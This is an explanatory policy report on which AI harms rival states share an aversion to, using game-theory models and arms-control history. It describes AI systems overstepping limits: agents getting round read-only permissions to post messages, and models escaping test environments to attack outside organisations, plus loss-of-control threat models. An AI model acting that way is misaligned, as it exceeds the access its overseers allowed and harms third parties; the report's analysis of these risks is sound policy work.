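# AI harms that rival states all want to avoid, and the limits of agreement on them

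## The four harms, the states concerned and the kinds of agreement

Governments that compete over artificial intelligence (AI) also say they want to prevent some of the harms it could cause. The four main ones are AI systems that escape human control, cyberattacks in which AI does much of the work, weapons that choose their own targets, and engineered viruses. Two or more states have a *shared aversion* to an outcome when each prefers that it not happen, whatever else they disagree on. Shared aversions have led to treaties before. American and Soviet leaders both feared nuclear war, and they signed agreements limiting nuclear arms while keeping their missiles aimed at each other.

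States have agreed on less about AI so far. An older treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, forbids its members to make weapons out of viruses, but no comparable ban covers the other three harms. In November 2026, governments that had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade agreed to continue the discussions until 2028.

### The four harms

AI takeover is the extreme case of what specialists call loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The survey's advisory panel has nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, including China. Loss of control would require AI systems that can undermine control, tend to do so, and are used where they have the access to do damage, such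 as in a power grid. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that the systems will never be capable enough or that monitoring will catch them.

The incidents so far are much smaller. In May 2026 thousands of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) run by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, accessed a German website where software developers write pages together. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, they had permission only to read it. They got round the restriction and posted about 18,000 messages, apparently to collect tips about the program they were running under. The headline's "takeover" overstates what was a nuisance, because a full takeover would mean that nobody could stop the agents afterwards.

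An AI-enabled cyberattack is an intrusion into computer systems, or sabotage of them, in which AI does a substantial part of the work. Bengio and colleagues cite a case that an AI developer reported in November 2025, in which an attacker used the developer's models for 80 to 90 per cent of the effort and people stepped in only at the critical decisions. On 4 December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that US officials suspect hackers tied to China of breaching several American agencies, including networks that the CIA and FBI use. The hackers' tool, Artex, can automate attacks and hit many organisations in quick succession. China's embassy in Washington denied the charge and called for new international rules on cybersecurity, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. The accusation rests on unnamed officials, so the case is weak evidence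 of who was responsible. Governments accused of cyberattacks commonly call for rules against them, as China did here.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that sensors pick up heat, shape or movement, the weapon compares the signal with a stored profile of a type of target, and a match triggers the strike. The person who activated it therefore cannot know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when. The definition covers more than the phrase "killer robot" suggests, including landmines and some guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, neither of which needs AI. It excludes drones that steer themselves towards a target that a person has picked,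 and software that recommends targets to an officer. The ICRC wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, but its definition is almost the same as the Pentagon's, which Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* quotes.

In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U drone, a loitering munition (a small aircraft that flies over an area until it finds something to strike). Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found an onboard computer able to run target-recognition software, but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the drone. On that evidence, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat. The evidence comes from one side in the war, but a drone with no means of taking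 orders is hard to explain in any other way.

An engineered virus, one whose genetic material someone has deliberately designed or altered, could start an epidemic. In the closest example, researchers used an AI model trained on biological data to generate a heavily modified virus from scratch. According to Bengio and colleagues, this was the first use of generative AI to design a whole genome. The virus infects bacteria, not people. AI can also help with ordinary laboratory work, and one model did better than 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. It is uncertain whether such help would let a novice make a weapon, because the novice would still need equipment, regulated materials and the skill to carry out difficult procedures.

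### Who could cause each harm

Cold War arms control dealt chiefly with states that threatened other states. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, points out that AI adds two sources of danger: non-state groups, and AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. He gives this as one reason why nuclear diplomacy is an imperfect guide (Sullivan (2026), *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*). If we count accidents with the unintended actions of AI systems, his division sorts the four harms as follows. A *third party* is anyone outside an agreement who could cause the harm, whether a criminal or terrorist group, a company, or another state.

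| Harm | A state, on purpose | A third party, on purpose | Nobody on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Unlikely, since the state would lose control too | Someone releases an AI system, or directs it to escape control | An AI system acts on its own against its makers' will |
| AI-enabled cyberattack | A state's hackers spy or sabotage | Criminals or terrorists attack for money or to do damage | AI agents break into outside systems during a test |
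| Autonomous weapon | An army uses it in war | A terrorist group sends out armed drones | The weapon strikes the wrong people, or sets off a wider conflict |
| Engineered virus | A secret state weapons programme | A terrorist group or a lone individual, perhaps with AI advice | An altered virus escapes from a laboratory |

Takeover belongs mostly under accident. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone might order an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe less human control would be good. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists the deliberate release of highly independent systems as one way people could lose control.

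Accidental cyberattacks by AI have already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, and its American competitor Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had got onto the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the European Commission plans formal proceedings against both. Agents at Alibaba, a Chinese company, have also exceeded their authority, so the problem affects both sides of the rivalry.

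The sorting matters because an agreement among states acts most directly on what states do. When two governments promise not to field a weapon, the promise covers the people who would have fielded it. A promise that nobody will release a virus also concerns terrorists, so each government must police its own laboratories and companies and rely on the other to do the same. The threat of retaliation cannot deter accidents, because nobody chooses them, so the useful promises there concern care beforehand and quick warning afterwards.

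### Which states matter

The United States and China come first because their companies build the most advanced AI. Sullivan calls them the world's only AI superpowers. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues that neither can prevent AI-assisted attacks alone, because if one country's models refuse to help and the other's do not, attackers will use the laxer ones. Hass and Chan call this "safety arbitrage" in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* Both countries are also potential targets, so they have a common interest in stopping such attackers, and acting on it requires little trust. Chan is much less hopeful about their armed forces, and doubts that either government would now accept binding limits on its own capabilities. Washington would also have to bind the private companies that build American AI, which compete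 with one another.

Russia and Israel matter more narrowly, as major makers of autonomous weapons. Long before the current wave of AI, Israel's industry built the Harpy, a radar-hunting drone that specialists often class as autonomous. At the Geneva meeting in November 2026, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, while nearly 100 countries wanted a treaty soon, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

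The number of countries in favour did not settle the matter, because the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member countries decide by consensus. Any one of them can block a proposal, so whatever passes tends towards what the most reluctant member will accept, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook, but they got a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. In the UN Security Council, only the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France hold a veto, but the first three are the states that matter most here. The countries that want a treaty could write one among themselves, but it would bind only those that joined.

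### What makes an agreement binding

Diplomats use the word "agreement" for anything from a treaty with inspectors to a sentence in a press release. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes agreements by how far the parties are legally bound, how precisely the rules describe what they must do, and how much authority they delegate to others to interpret the rules, check compliance or judge disputes. Each is a matter of degree, and each can be high while the others are low.

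A *binding agreement* creates duties under international law, while a *political commitment* is a public promise by governments that carries no legal duty. The two can have the same content, and the difference depends on whether the parties meant to be legally bound. Western and Communist governments kept the 1975 Helsinki Final Act political by specifying that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty. A state that breaks a treaty owes reparation to the state it has injured, which may also suspend obligations of its own in response. A change in interests alone is not a legal defence. If a state breaks a political commitment, the other side can protest or apply political pressure, but it has no legal claim.

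Even treaties, however, usually let states leave. Most arms-control agreements repeat a clause from the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 that lets a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

"Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is a more precise rule than "do not drive recklessly". The vaguer rule can work within a country because courts settle its meaning case by case. Between states there is often no such court, so the governments that a vague rule is supposed to restrain interpret it themselves. Abbott and colleagues note that some treaty duties are so general that nobody can meaningfully assess whether a state has complied. A duty to "keep AI under human control" would have the same problem unless the parties specified which systems it covered and what a human must be able to do.

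Delegation ranges from none at all, through a body that only collects information, to a court with binding powers. Arms control has usually involved little of it. Abbott and colleagues rate the US–Soviet treaties high on obligation and precision but low on delegation. The two powers wrote detailed limits on weapons and then checked on each other, without an outside judge. Rivals that refuse to submit to a third party can therefore still bind themselves, provided each can see what the other is doing.

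The instruments that recur in AI diplomacy score very differently on these tests. The ratings for treaties come from Abbott and colleagues, and the other ratings apply their method.

| Instrument | Legal obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms-control treaty of the US–Soviet type | High | High | Low |
| UN General Assembly resolution | Low | Varies | Low |
| UN Security Council decision | High | Varies | Sometimes high |
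| Joint statement by leaders | None | Usually low | None |
| Hotline | Little: at most, to keep the line open | High on equipment, none on conduct | None |

The legal force of a UN resolution depends on which body adopts it. The General Assembly, where every member has a vote, has no formal power to make law, although its declarations often sound like law. The Security Council can impose duties, as it did when it required Iraq to accept inspections and the destruction of its weapons. States can also make joint statements, as Presidents Biden and Xi did in November 2024 when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Sullivan, that statement took more than a year to negotiate, yet neither country could bring a legal claim if the other ignored it. A hotline commits states to even less. Chan recommends one for AI emergencies so that a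 government under attack could ask who was responsible before retaliating, and avoid striking the wrong country. A hotline would not limit anyone's weapons, but it could be more useful in a crisis than a vague treaty.

For this reason Abbott and colleagues decline to call the harder forms better. Their tests measure the form of a promise, not whether states keep it. Soft promises can also harden. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer was binding but mostly general, and two years later governments added precise rules in the Montreal Protocol. Still, states choose their words as though the legal form matters. The Geneva delegates negotiated past four in the morning over a text that left open whether any accord in 2028 would be binding.

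Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that no responsible country wants to unleash a catastrophe, and that a shared sense of threat may be enough to make rivals cooperate even where formal regulation is out of reach. But he also quotes President Trump, who said of the AI race in the summer of 2026 that whoever wins it "is probably going to win, period". A government can dread an engineered epidemic or a runaway AI system and still refuse any limit that might make it lose the lead. Among the obstacles to a treaty, Sullivan would put the difficulty of checking compliance first, since an inspector can count missiles and warheads but can hardly count algorithms, let alone work out everything that a given one can do.

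## What it means for rivals to share an aversion

A government that promises to prevent a harm may mean only that it does not want to suffer the harm, that it wants nobody to cause it, itself included, or that it is ready to give something up to prevent it. Officials rarely say which they mean, and only the third attitude leads a state to accept limits on itself.

Rival states share an aversion only if they want to avoid the same outcome. The American government does not want anyone to sabotage American power stations, and the Chinese government feels the same about Chinese ones, but either could protect its own stations while attacking the other's. An epidemic that crosses borders is a single event that would harm both. A common fear of cyberattacks is therefore different from a common fear of a pandemic.

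Two states can also share an aversion but differ in how much they would sacrifice to act on it. After the First World War, neither Britain nor France wanted to fight Germany again. France kept the larger army and moved faster against German assertiveness, partly because it thought Germany more dangerous and partly because it would sacrifice more for its security, as the American political scientist Robert Jervis recounts in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). How much each side must give up matters in talks about AI too. In Hass and Chan, Chan also proposes that Washington and Beijing swap limited information about attempts to misuse AI, such as attackers' prompts and apparent aims. Each government would give up far less by doing this than by accepting binding limits, which he thinks neither is likely to do.

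In *After Hegemony*, Keohane uses "cooperation" only for cases in which governments adjust what they would otherwise have done. When their separate policies already suit one another, he calls this harmony. Two governments that each guard their own laboratories against theft are in harmony. They begin to cooperate when one changes its behaviour for the other's sake and expects something in return.

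### Coordination and collaboration

Rivals can easily avoid some harms together, because nobody gains by causing them. In *Coordination and collaboration* (1982), reprinted in his *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), the political scientist Arthur Stein distinguished these from harms that are harder to avoid together.

Suppose two cars reach a crossing at the same moment. Both drivers want above all to avoid a collision, and each would like to go first. Either order is safe, so all they need is a rule, such as giving way to the car on the right. A driver who ignores the rule risks a crash, so the rule needs little outside enforcement. Stein calls this a *dilemma of common aversions* and its remedy *coordination*. International air traffic works the same way. Control centres must always have enough English speakers on duty, and pilots who fly abroad must know enough English to talk to them. A state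 that dislikes such a rule may break it, but it will do so openly, to try to push the others towards a rule it likes better.

In a *dilemma of common interests*, each side gains by cheating. For example, two rivals may both prefer disarming together to arming together. But arms protect a state against an armed rival and give it the upper hand over an unarmed one, so each is better off arming whatever the other does. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. The remedy is *collaboration*, in which the parties must define what counts as cheating and each must be able to detect it at once. Stein's example is the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range nuclear weapons.

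Stein's "common aversion" is narrower than it sounds. He puts overgrazing among the dilemmas of common interests, although herders who share a pasture all dread its ruin. Each herder would fare even worse if he held back while the others grazed it bare, because he would lose the grass without having had his share. Stein puts arms control in the same category, although both superpowers dreaded nuclear war. Rivals who fear the same catastrophe may be in either kind of dilemma, depending on what each would do if it were sure the other was holding back.

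### When each fears the other's arms

Sometimes a state would hold back if its rivals did. Jervis illustrates this with a story from Rousseau. A group of hunters surrounds a stag, and if everyone stays in place, they will all eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others go hungry. Everyone prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, so nobody wants to leave as long as the rest stay.

Stein thinks such hunters need no institution. Once each knows what the others want, all will stay in the hunt, and a treaty can only reassure them. His example is extradition, where some governments hand over fugitives on an informal promise that the other side will do the same, while others want that promise written into a treaty.

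Jervis is less confident, and his view is more convincing for governments. A hunter may suspect that another has misunderstood the plan, cannot resist a rabbit, or distrusts a third. If he says so, the others become more likely to leave, which gives him a better reason to leave first. States have further reasons for doubt, because today's leaders cannot bind their successors and much of what a state does to make itself safer makes others less safe. Jervis calls this second problem the security dilemma. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could raid Germany's trade and cut off its colonies, whatever the British intended.

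Governments that overlook this effect misread each other. If Washington believes that Beijing knows American weapons are purely defensive, it will take any Chinese build-up as proof of aggression. Governments can also make the opposite mistake. In the 1930s British leaders understood the security dilemma well and mistakenly treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances.

Jervis argues that states are more likely to cooperate when they gain more from mutual restraint, gain less from exploiting the other side, lose less from being exploited, lose more when both refuse, and more strongly expect the other to cooperate. He puts most weight on the fear of being exploited. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until a troublemaker on the Continent had shown its intentions because it was an island, but Austria had strong neighbours and could not wait. American officials debating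 a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb also disagreed about how vulnerable their country was. Opponents thought it could survive a Soviet lead in the new weapon, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe "all but certain".

### A model with two states

A small model can show how much fear is enough. Two states each choose to restrain themselves or to pursue a dangerous capability, and each outcome is scored by how good it is for each state. If both restrain themselves, each gets 3. If only one pursues the capability, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both pursue it, each gets 2, because neither gains a lead and both have spent the money. The combined score differs between outcomes, so both states can lose at once. According to *The Future of Arms Control*, potential enemies have something to bargain about because war and preparations for war share this feature.

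If either state pursues, there is now also a probability *q* of a catastrophe in which both states lose a further 10. The average loss is 10*q* for each state, including one that held back.

| One state's choice and its rival's | No catastrophe possible | Probability *q* | *q* = 0.05 | *q* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues, rival restrains | 4 | 4 − 10*q* | 3.5 | 2 |
| Restrains, rival restrains | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
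| Pursues, rival pursues | 2 | 2 − 10*q* | 1.5 | 0 |
| Restrains, rival pursues | 1 | 1 − 10*q* | 0.5 | −1 |

If its rival restrains, a state gets 3 by restraining and 4 − 10*q* by pursuing, so pursuing is better when *q* is below 0.1. If the rival pursues, the state gets 1 − 10*q* by restraining and 2 − 10*q* by pursuing. Pursuing is then better by 1 at any value of *q*, because the rival has already created the danger. So when *q* is below 0.1, a state does better to pursue whatever its rival does. At *q* = 0.05, both pursue and get 1.5 each, whereas both would get 3 by restraining. Both are averse to the catastrophe, but each helps create the risk of it, so they are still in Stein's dilemma of common interests.

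At *q* = 0.2 a state that pursues alone gets 2, less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint. Neither state now wants to pursue if the other restrains, so the two are in the position of the stag hunters. But a state that restrains alone gets −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get if both pursued. Its choice therefore depends on the probability *p* that it thinks the other will restrain. On average, restraining brings 3*p* − (1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 1, and pursuing brings 2*p*. The two are equal when *p* is one half, so the state should restrain if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same.

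For any *q* above 0.1, the confidence a state needs in its rival's restraint is 1 divided by 10*q*. At *q* = 0.12 it must be 83 per cent sure that its rival will hold back, and at *q* = 0.5 only 20 per cent sure. Greater danger therefore makes restraint possible with less trust, but some trust is still necessary. Suppose two governments both believe that *q* is 0.2, but each thinks the other only 40 per cent likely to hold back. Each then expects 0.6 from restraining and 0.8 from pursuing, so both pursue, only because each has underrated the other's fear.

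The result is worse when the fears really differ. Suppose a worried state believes that *q* is 0.2 and a doubter believes it is 0.05. The doubter pursues, because at 0.05 it gains by pursuing whatever the worried state does. The worried state can work this out, so it pursues too, since it would get −1 by restraining and 0 by pursuing. It joins in something it thinks has a one-in-five chance of ending in disaster, because the doubter has already created the danger and staying out would only mean losing the lead as well.

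Stein remarks that where only one side is bound to gain by cheating, the terms will probably be lopsided, because the agreement must constrain that side and reassure the other. In the model, the agreement must limit and inspect the doubter, and give the worried state proof that the limits hold. The worried state could also promise to transfer a benefit worth 0.75 to the doubter for as long as both restrained. The doubter would then get 3.75 from mutual restraint against 3.5 from pursuing alone, and the worried state would still have 2.25 against 2. Any transfer between 0.5 and 1 works, provided that each trusts the other to keep the bargain. Jervis points out that even a benefit that goes entirely to the other side can be worth giving, because it makes that side more likely to cooperate. The worried state might give up less if it could use better evidence of the danger to persuade the doubter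 that *q* was well above 0.1.

Governments do not always consider all four outcomes. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The analysts weighed what would happen if only Britain built a railway, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. They did not consider the possibility that neither would build, so they never compared an arms race with an agreement to avoid one.

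### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Leaders who say "if we don't build it, they will" assume a low *q* or a hopelessly low *p*. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the popular case for racing rests on this assumption, and rejects it. Researchers have studied the same question with more elaborate models, most of them about *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work.

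Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, put the dispute in terms of belief. An American government might see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it builds. But the 20 per cent comes from distrust, and Katzke and Futerman argue that two governments that both understood the dangers would rather neither built it. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. They start from the racers' own premise that a superintelligence could overwhelm a nuclear power. Such a machine could also ruin its maker if it got out of control, and a rival might go to war to stop it. This argument is persuasive against someone who expects the winner to dominate the world, but less so against the doubter in the model, a leader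 who expects AI to bring a solid military lead and no catastrophe.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller calculation. Two states each choose to pause or race. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe for the winner and the loser alike, and the more capable state is likelier to win. The paper compares the harm from a catastrophe with the prize, meaning the value of winning safely. Suppose the rivals are evenly matched and fairly sure what the technology requires, and the winner takes everything. If the harm would be less than about 1.6 times the prize, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they may both pause or both race, depending on trust. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

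The small model has no equivalent of that highest range, in which a state restrains whatever its rival does. A state that restrains alone in the small model does not reduce the danger. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses may still win the race, and do so safely, so its caution lowers the risk for everyone. Their model also includes a case of unequal rivals, where the leader is frightened enough to pause and the laggard takes the chance to overtake.

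A leader who took extinction seriously would surely consider it more than nine times as bad as any prize is good. The conclusion therefore depends on the 15 per cent figure, and experts disagree about it. Roussel and colleagues report median estimates of around 5 per cent for human extinction. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes that bad. Neither the doubter's 0.05 nor the worried state's 0.2 would be an unusual view. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are growing more worried, but much of their evidence is open letters, polls and the creation of safety institutes, which show concern but not what anyone would give up.

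Public signals from Washington, however, point toward a race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite President Trump's talk of winning the race and a congressional commission's 2024 proposal for a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. They do not think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American race could create the rival it was meant to beat, since China would have a reason to race if it expected the United States to do so.

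Two studies from RAND, an American research institute, make different assumptions about the race to artificial general intelligence. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, starts from the pessimistic case and includes the profits that states earn along the way. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that conditions for cooperation can appear once a model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of the technology. Whether a theorist finds a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends largely on how much danger the payoffs include, so we cannot tell from these models which game governments are actually playing.

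### What the model leaves out

The numbers in the small model are invented, and different numbers would move the threshold of 0.1. The general pattern would remain the same. A small shared danger does not stop a race, a larger one makes restraint possible, and whether the rivals hold back depends on the one who doubts the danger more.

It assumes that one pursuer creates as much danger as two. Suppose instead that a state pursuing alone creates a 5 per cent risk, while two states racing each other cut corners and create a 25 per cent risk. Pursuing alone then brings 3.5, mutual restraint 3, restraining alone 0.5 and mutual pursuit −0.5. Each state now wants to pursue if the other restrains, and to restrain if the other pursues. This is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Here, greater fear of the crash rewards whichever driver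 can convince the other that he will not swerve, rather than producing mutual restraint. Jervis notes that one way to do this is to pretend not to understand the danger. Stein thinks rivals can escape Chicken either by settling who gives way or by agreeing that both will. But the second kind of agreement is not self-enforcing, because a driver who is sure that the other will swerve is tempted to keep going.

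The two states also choose only once, without knowing each other's choice, whereas real governments act repeatedly and can punish cheating later. They have only two options, although Stein observes that most arms-control agreements have allowed both sides to build more weapons within agreed limits. They care about their own payoffs and not about *relative gains*, meaning what one state gains compared with its rival. Each state also acts as a single decision-maker, whereas in the United States a president faces an election every four years and companies decide much of what the country builds. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would shrink the range in which a pause is rational, since the others must trust each additional racer. They also expect a state unsure whether it is ahead or behind to be more willing to pause.

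### Helping a rival without giving anything up

Rivals can cooperate as well as exercise restraint. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes four reasons why states work with their rivals on technology that matters to their security.

Rival states cooperate on some risks because no one state can manage them alone. The United States and China have agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrencies because the criminals operate across borders. States also cooperate to make each other's behaviour less alarming. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members flew unarmed aircraft with agreed sensors over one another's territory, and the country they flew over could inspect the plane before take-off. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021. Rivals also cooperate to share costs, which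 has little to do with fear. The United States and Russia built the International Space Station together, and rival powers are jointly funding ITER, an experimental fusion reactor.

A state can act on a shared aversion by giving its rival a safety device, without needing a promise in return. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of the permissive action link, a device that prevents the unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides gained from preventing an accidental escalation, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away weapon secrets. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) studies such transfers. The two superpowers cooperated on nuclear safety and security even during the Cold War. States could share AI safety methods in a similar way, as long as the methods do not also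 make the rival's systems more capable.

In the small model, though, shared safety research helps rivals that are already racing but may weaken an agreement that rests on fear alone. Suppose the research cuts *q* from 0.2 to 0.05. Two states that were already racing now get 1.5 each instead of 0. But if fear had been holding them back, each was getting 3, and the lower risk gives both a reason to pursue the technology, which leaves them with 1.5 each.

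Disputes over other issues can also end cooperation that is plainly useful and requires little of either side. The United States and China both want to keep nuclear material away from terrorists, and ten years ago they opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed joint work on the subject between the two governments, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

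### Four questions to put to each harm

The model turns on four things that differ from one harm to another.

One question is whether the harm strikes the state that causes it, as the model assumed. If a state's pursuit endangers only its rival, a lone pursuer keeps its payoff of 4, and pursuing is always the better choice, however large *q* becomes. At *q* = 0.2, the payoffs would be 4 for pursuing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 0 for mutual pursuit and −1 for restraining alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states have a great deal to gain from an agreement but each still gains by breaking it. Such an agreement needs the policing that Stein describes.

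It also matters how long the advantage would last, since a lead that the rival can copy within months is worth less than a permanent one. If pursuing the capability alone brought 3.5 instead of 4, restraint could be worthwhile from *q* = 0.05 instead of 0.1, and even the doubter would be about to change its mind. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be decisive only if it arrived in a sudden leap and could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent, because other states could keep pace if it came gradually.

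The model depends on how likely leaders think the harm is, which may be far from the true probability. Physical demonstrations make such beliefs more accurate, which is why nobody has to argue about whether nuclear weapons work. Rendall and colleagues point out that tests of AI's abilities are imprecise, so governments are likely to reach different conclusions about where they stand. For the same reason, two rival governments may disagree about the danger, and the less worried one will set the pace of AI development.

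Finally, rival states have less reason for restraint if someone else could cause the harm. Suppose a terrorist group had a 50% chance of causing the same catastrophe, whatever the two states did. At *q* = 0.2, a state that pursues would then add only 10 percentage points to the danger, because half the time the catastrophe would happen anyway. Restraint would be no better than pursuit, even for a state certain that its rival will show restraint. The two governments could still share warnings about such a group without their armies giving up anything.

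## Engineered viruses and a ban without inspectors

An epidemic virus seems the easiest harm for rival states to renounce. Because it spreads from person to person, it cannot be aimed and may well come back to the country that released it. States that want to threaten each other also have better weapons. This reasoning does not hold for every biological weapon, so a government may gain by cheating on a ban that has no inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has none, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it.

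### Weapons that come back and weapons that do not

In the small model, the catastrophe harms the state that causes it as much as it harms the rival. A contagious virus comes close to this. COVID-19 reached almost every country within months, and no government could confine it to one place.

A state might try to protect itself by vaccinating its own people first. Suppose a vaccine cut its loss from 10 to 4. At *q* = 0.2, pursuing the weapon alone would then bring it 3.2, slightly more than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint, so it would again have a reason to pursue the weapon. But a government can hardly vaccinate a whole population in secret, and the vaccine may not work against a virus that changes as it spreads. A ruthless government might settle for vaccinating only its army, which would be easier.

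Other biological weapons do not spread back to the attacker. Anthrax spores kill people who breathe them in, but patients almost never infect anyone else, so an army could use anthrax against a city or an air base much as it would use poison gas. Most agents in the American arsenal of the 1960s also rarely spread between people. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that governments must also prepare for biological threats to farming and military equipment. A state that attacks a crop it does not grow has little to fear from the disease. In the model, weapons like these create a prisoner's dilemma. The Convention bans them along with the contagious ones, so a shared fear of epidemics supports only part of it.

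### Why the Soviet Union cheated

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. He said their effects were unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable, and that they might cause global epidemics. Advisers such as the biologist Matthew Meselson argued that germ weapons added little to the country's thousands of nuclear weapons, and that American research might show poorer countries how to build a cheap substitute for them. Nixon also hoped that other countries would follow. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) quotes him as saying that the American example might contribute to "an atmosphere of peace and understanding between nations".

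The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons too, but in the mid-1970s, after signing the Convention, its leaders created Biopreparat, a biological weapons organisation that posed as a civilian drug enterprise and came to employ tens of thousands of people. Its scientists worked on anthrax and, despite the danger of contagion, on smallpox and the Marburg virus, which spread between people.

Part of the explanation is that the Soviets did not believe Nixon. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. In terms of the model, they put the chance of American restraint near zero. The treaty gave them no way to find out they were wrong, because no Soviet inspector could visit an American laboratory. The lack of inspectors made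 cheating easier and also made it harder to believe that a country was complying.

The Soviet Union is not known to have used these weapons in war. Fear that a virus will spread back to their own people strongly discourages leaders from releasing it, but does much less to discourage them from developing and storing it, since they can tell themselves that they will never need it. Storing biological weapons is also dangerous. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat until 1992, when President Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

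The claim that states have better weapons than biological ones is even weaker for those without nuclear weapons. Iraq had no nuclear weapons in the 1980s, and it made anthrax and botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison.

### Fifty years of the Convention

Members of the Convention promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban depends on an agent's purpose, which an inspector cannot see. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some specialists now think true verification may be impossible because the same equipment makes medicines and weapons. Negotiators once considered restricting breweries (Lewis, 2026, *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*). A member that suspects another of cheating may complain to the UN Security Council, where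 the Soviet Union had a veto.

After the Soviet and Iraqi programmes came to light, members spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and site visits. The United States rejected it in 2001. American officials said that it would not reliably catch cheats and would expose secrets of the country's defence laboratories and drug companies. The same rules would have put a much heavier burden on countries with large biotechnology industries, which have more to show inspectors. The talks required consensus, so the American refusal ended them, although several delegations wanted to continue (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025).

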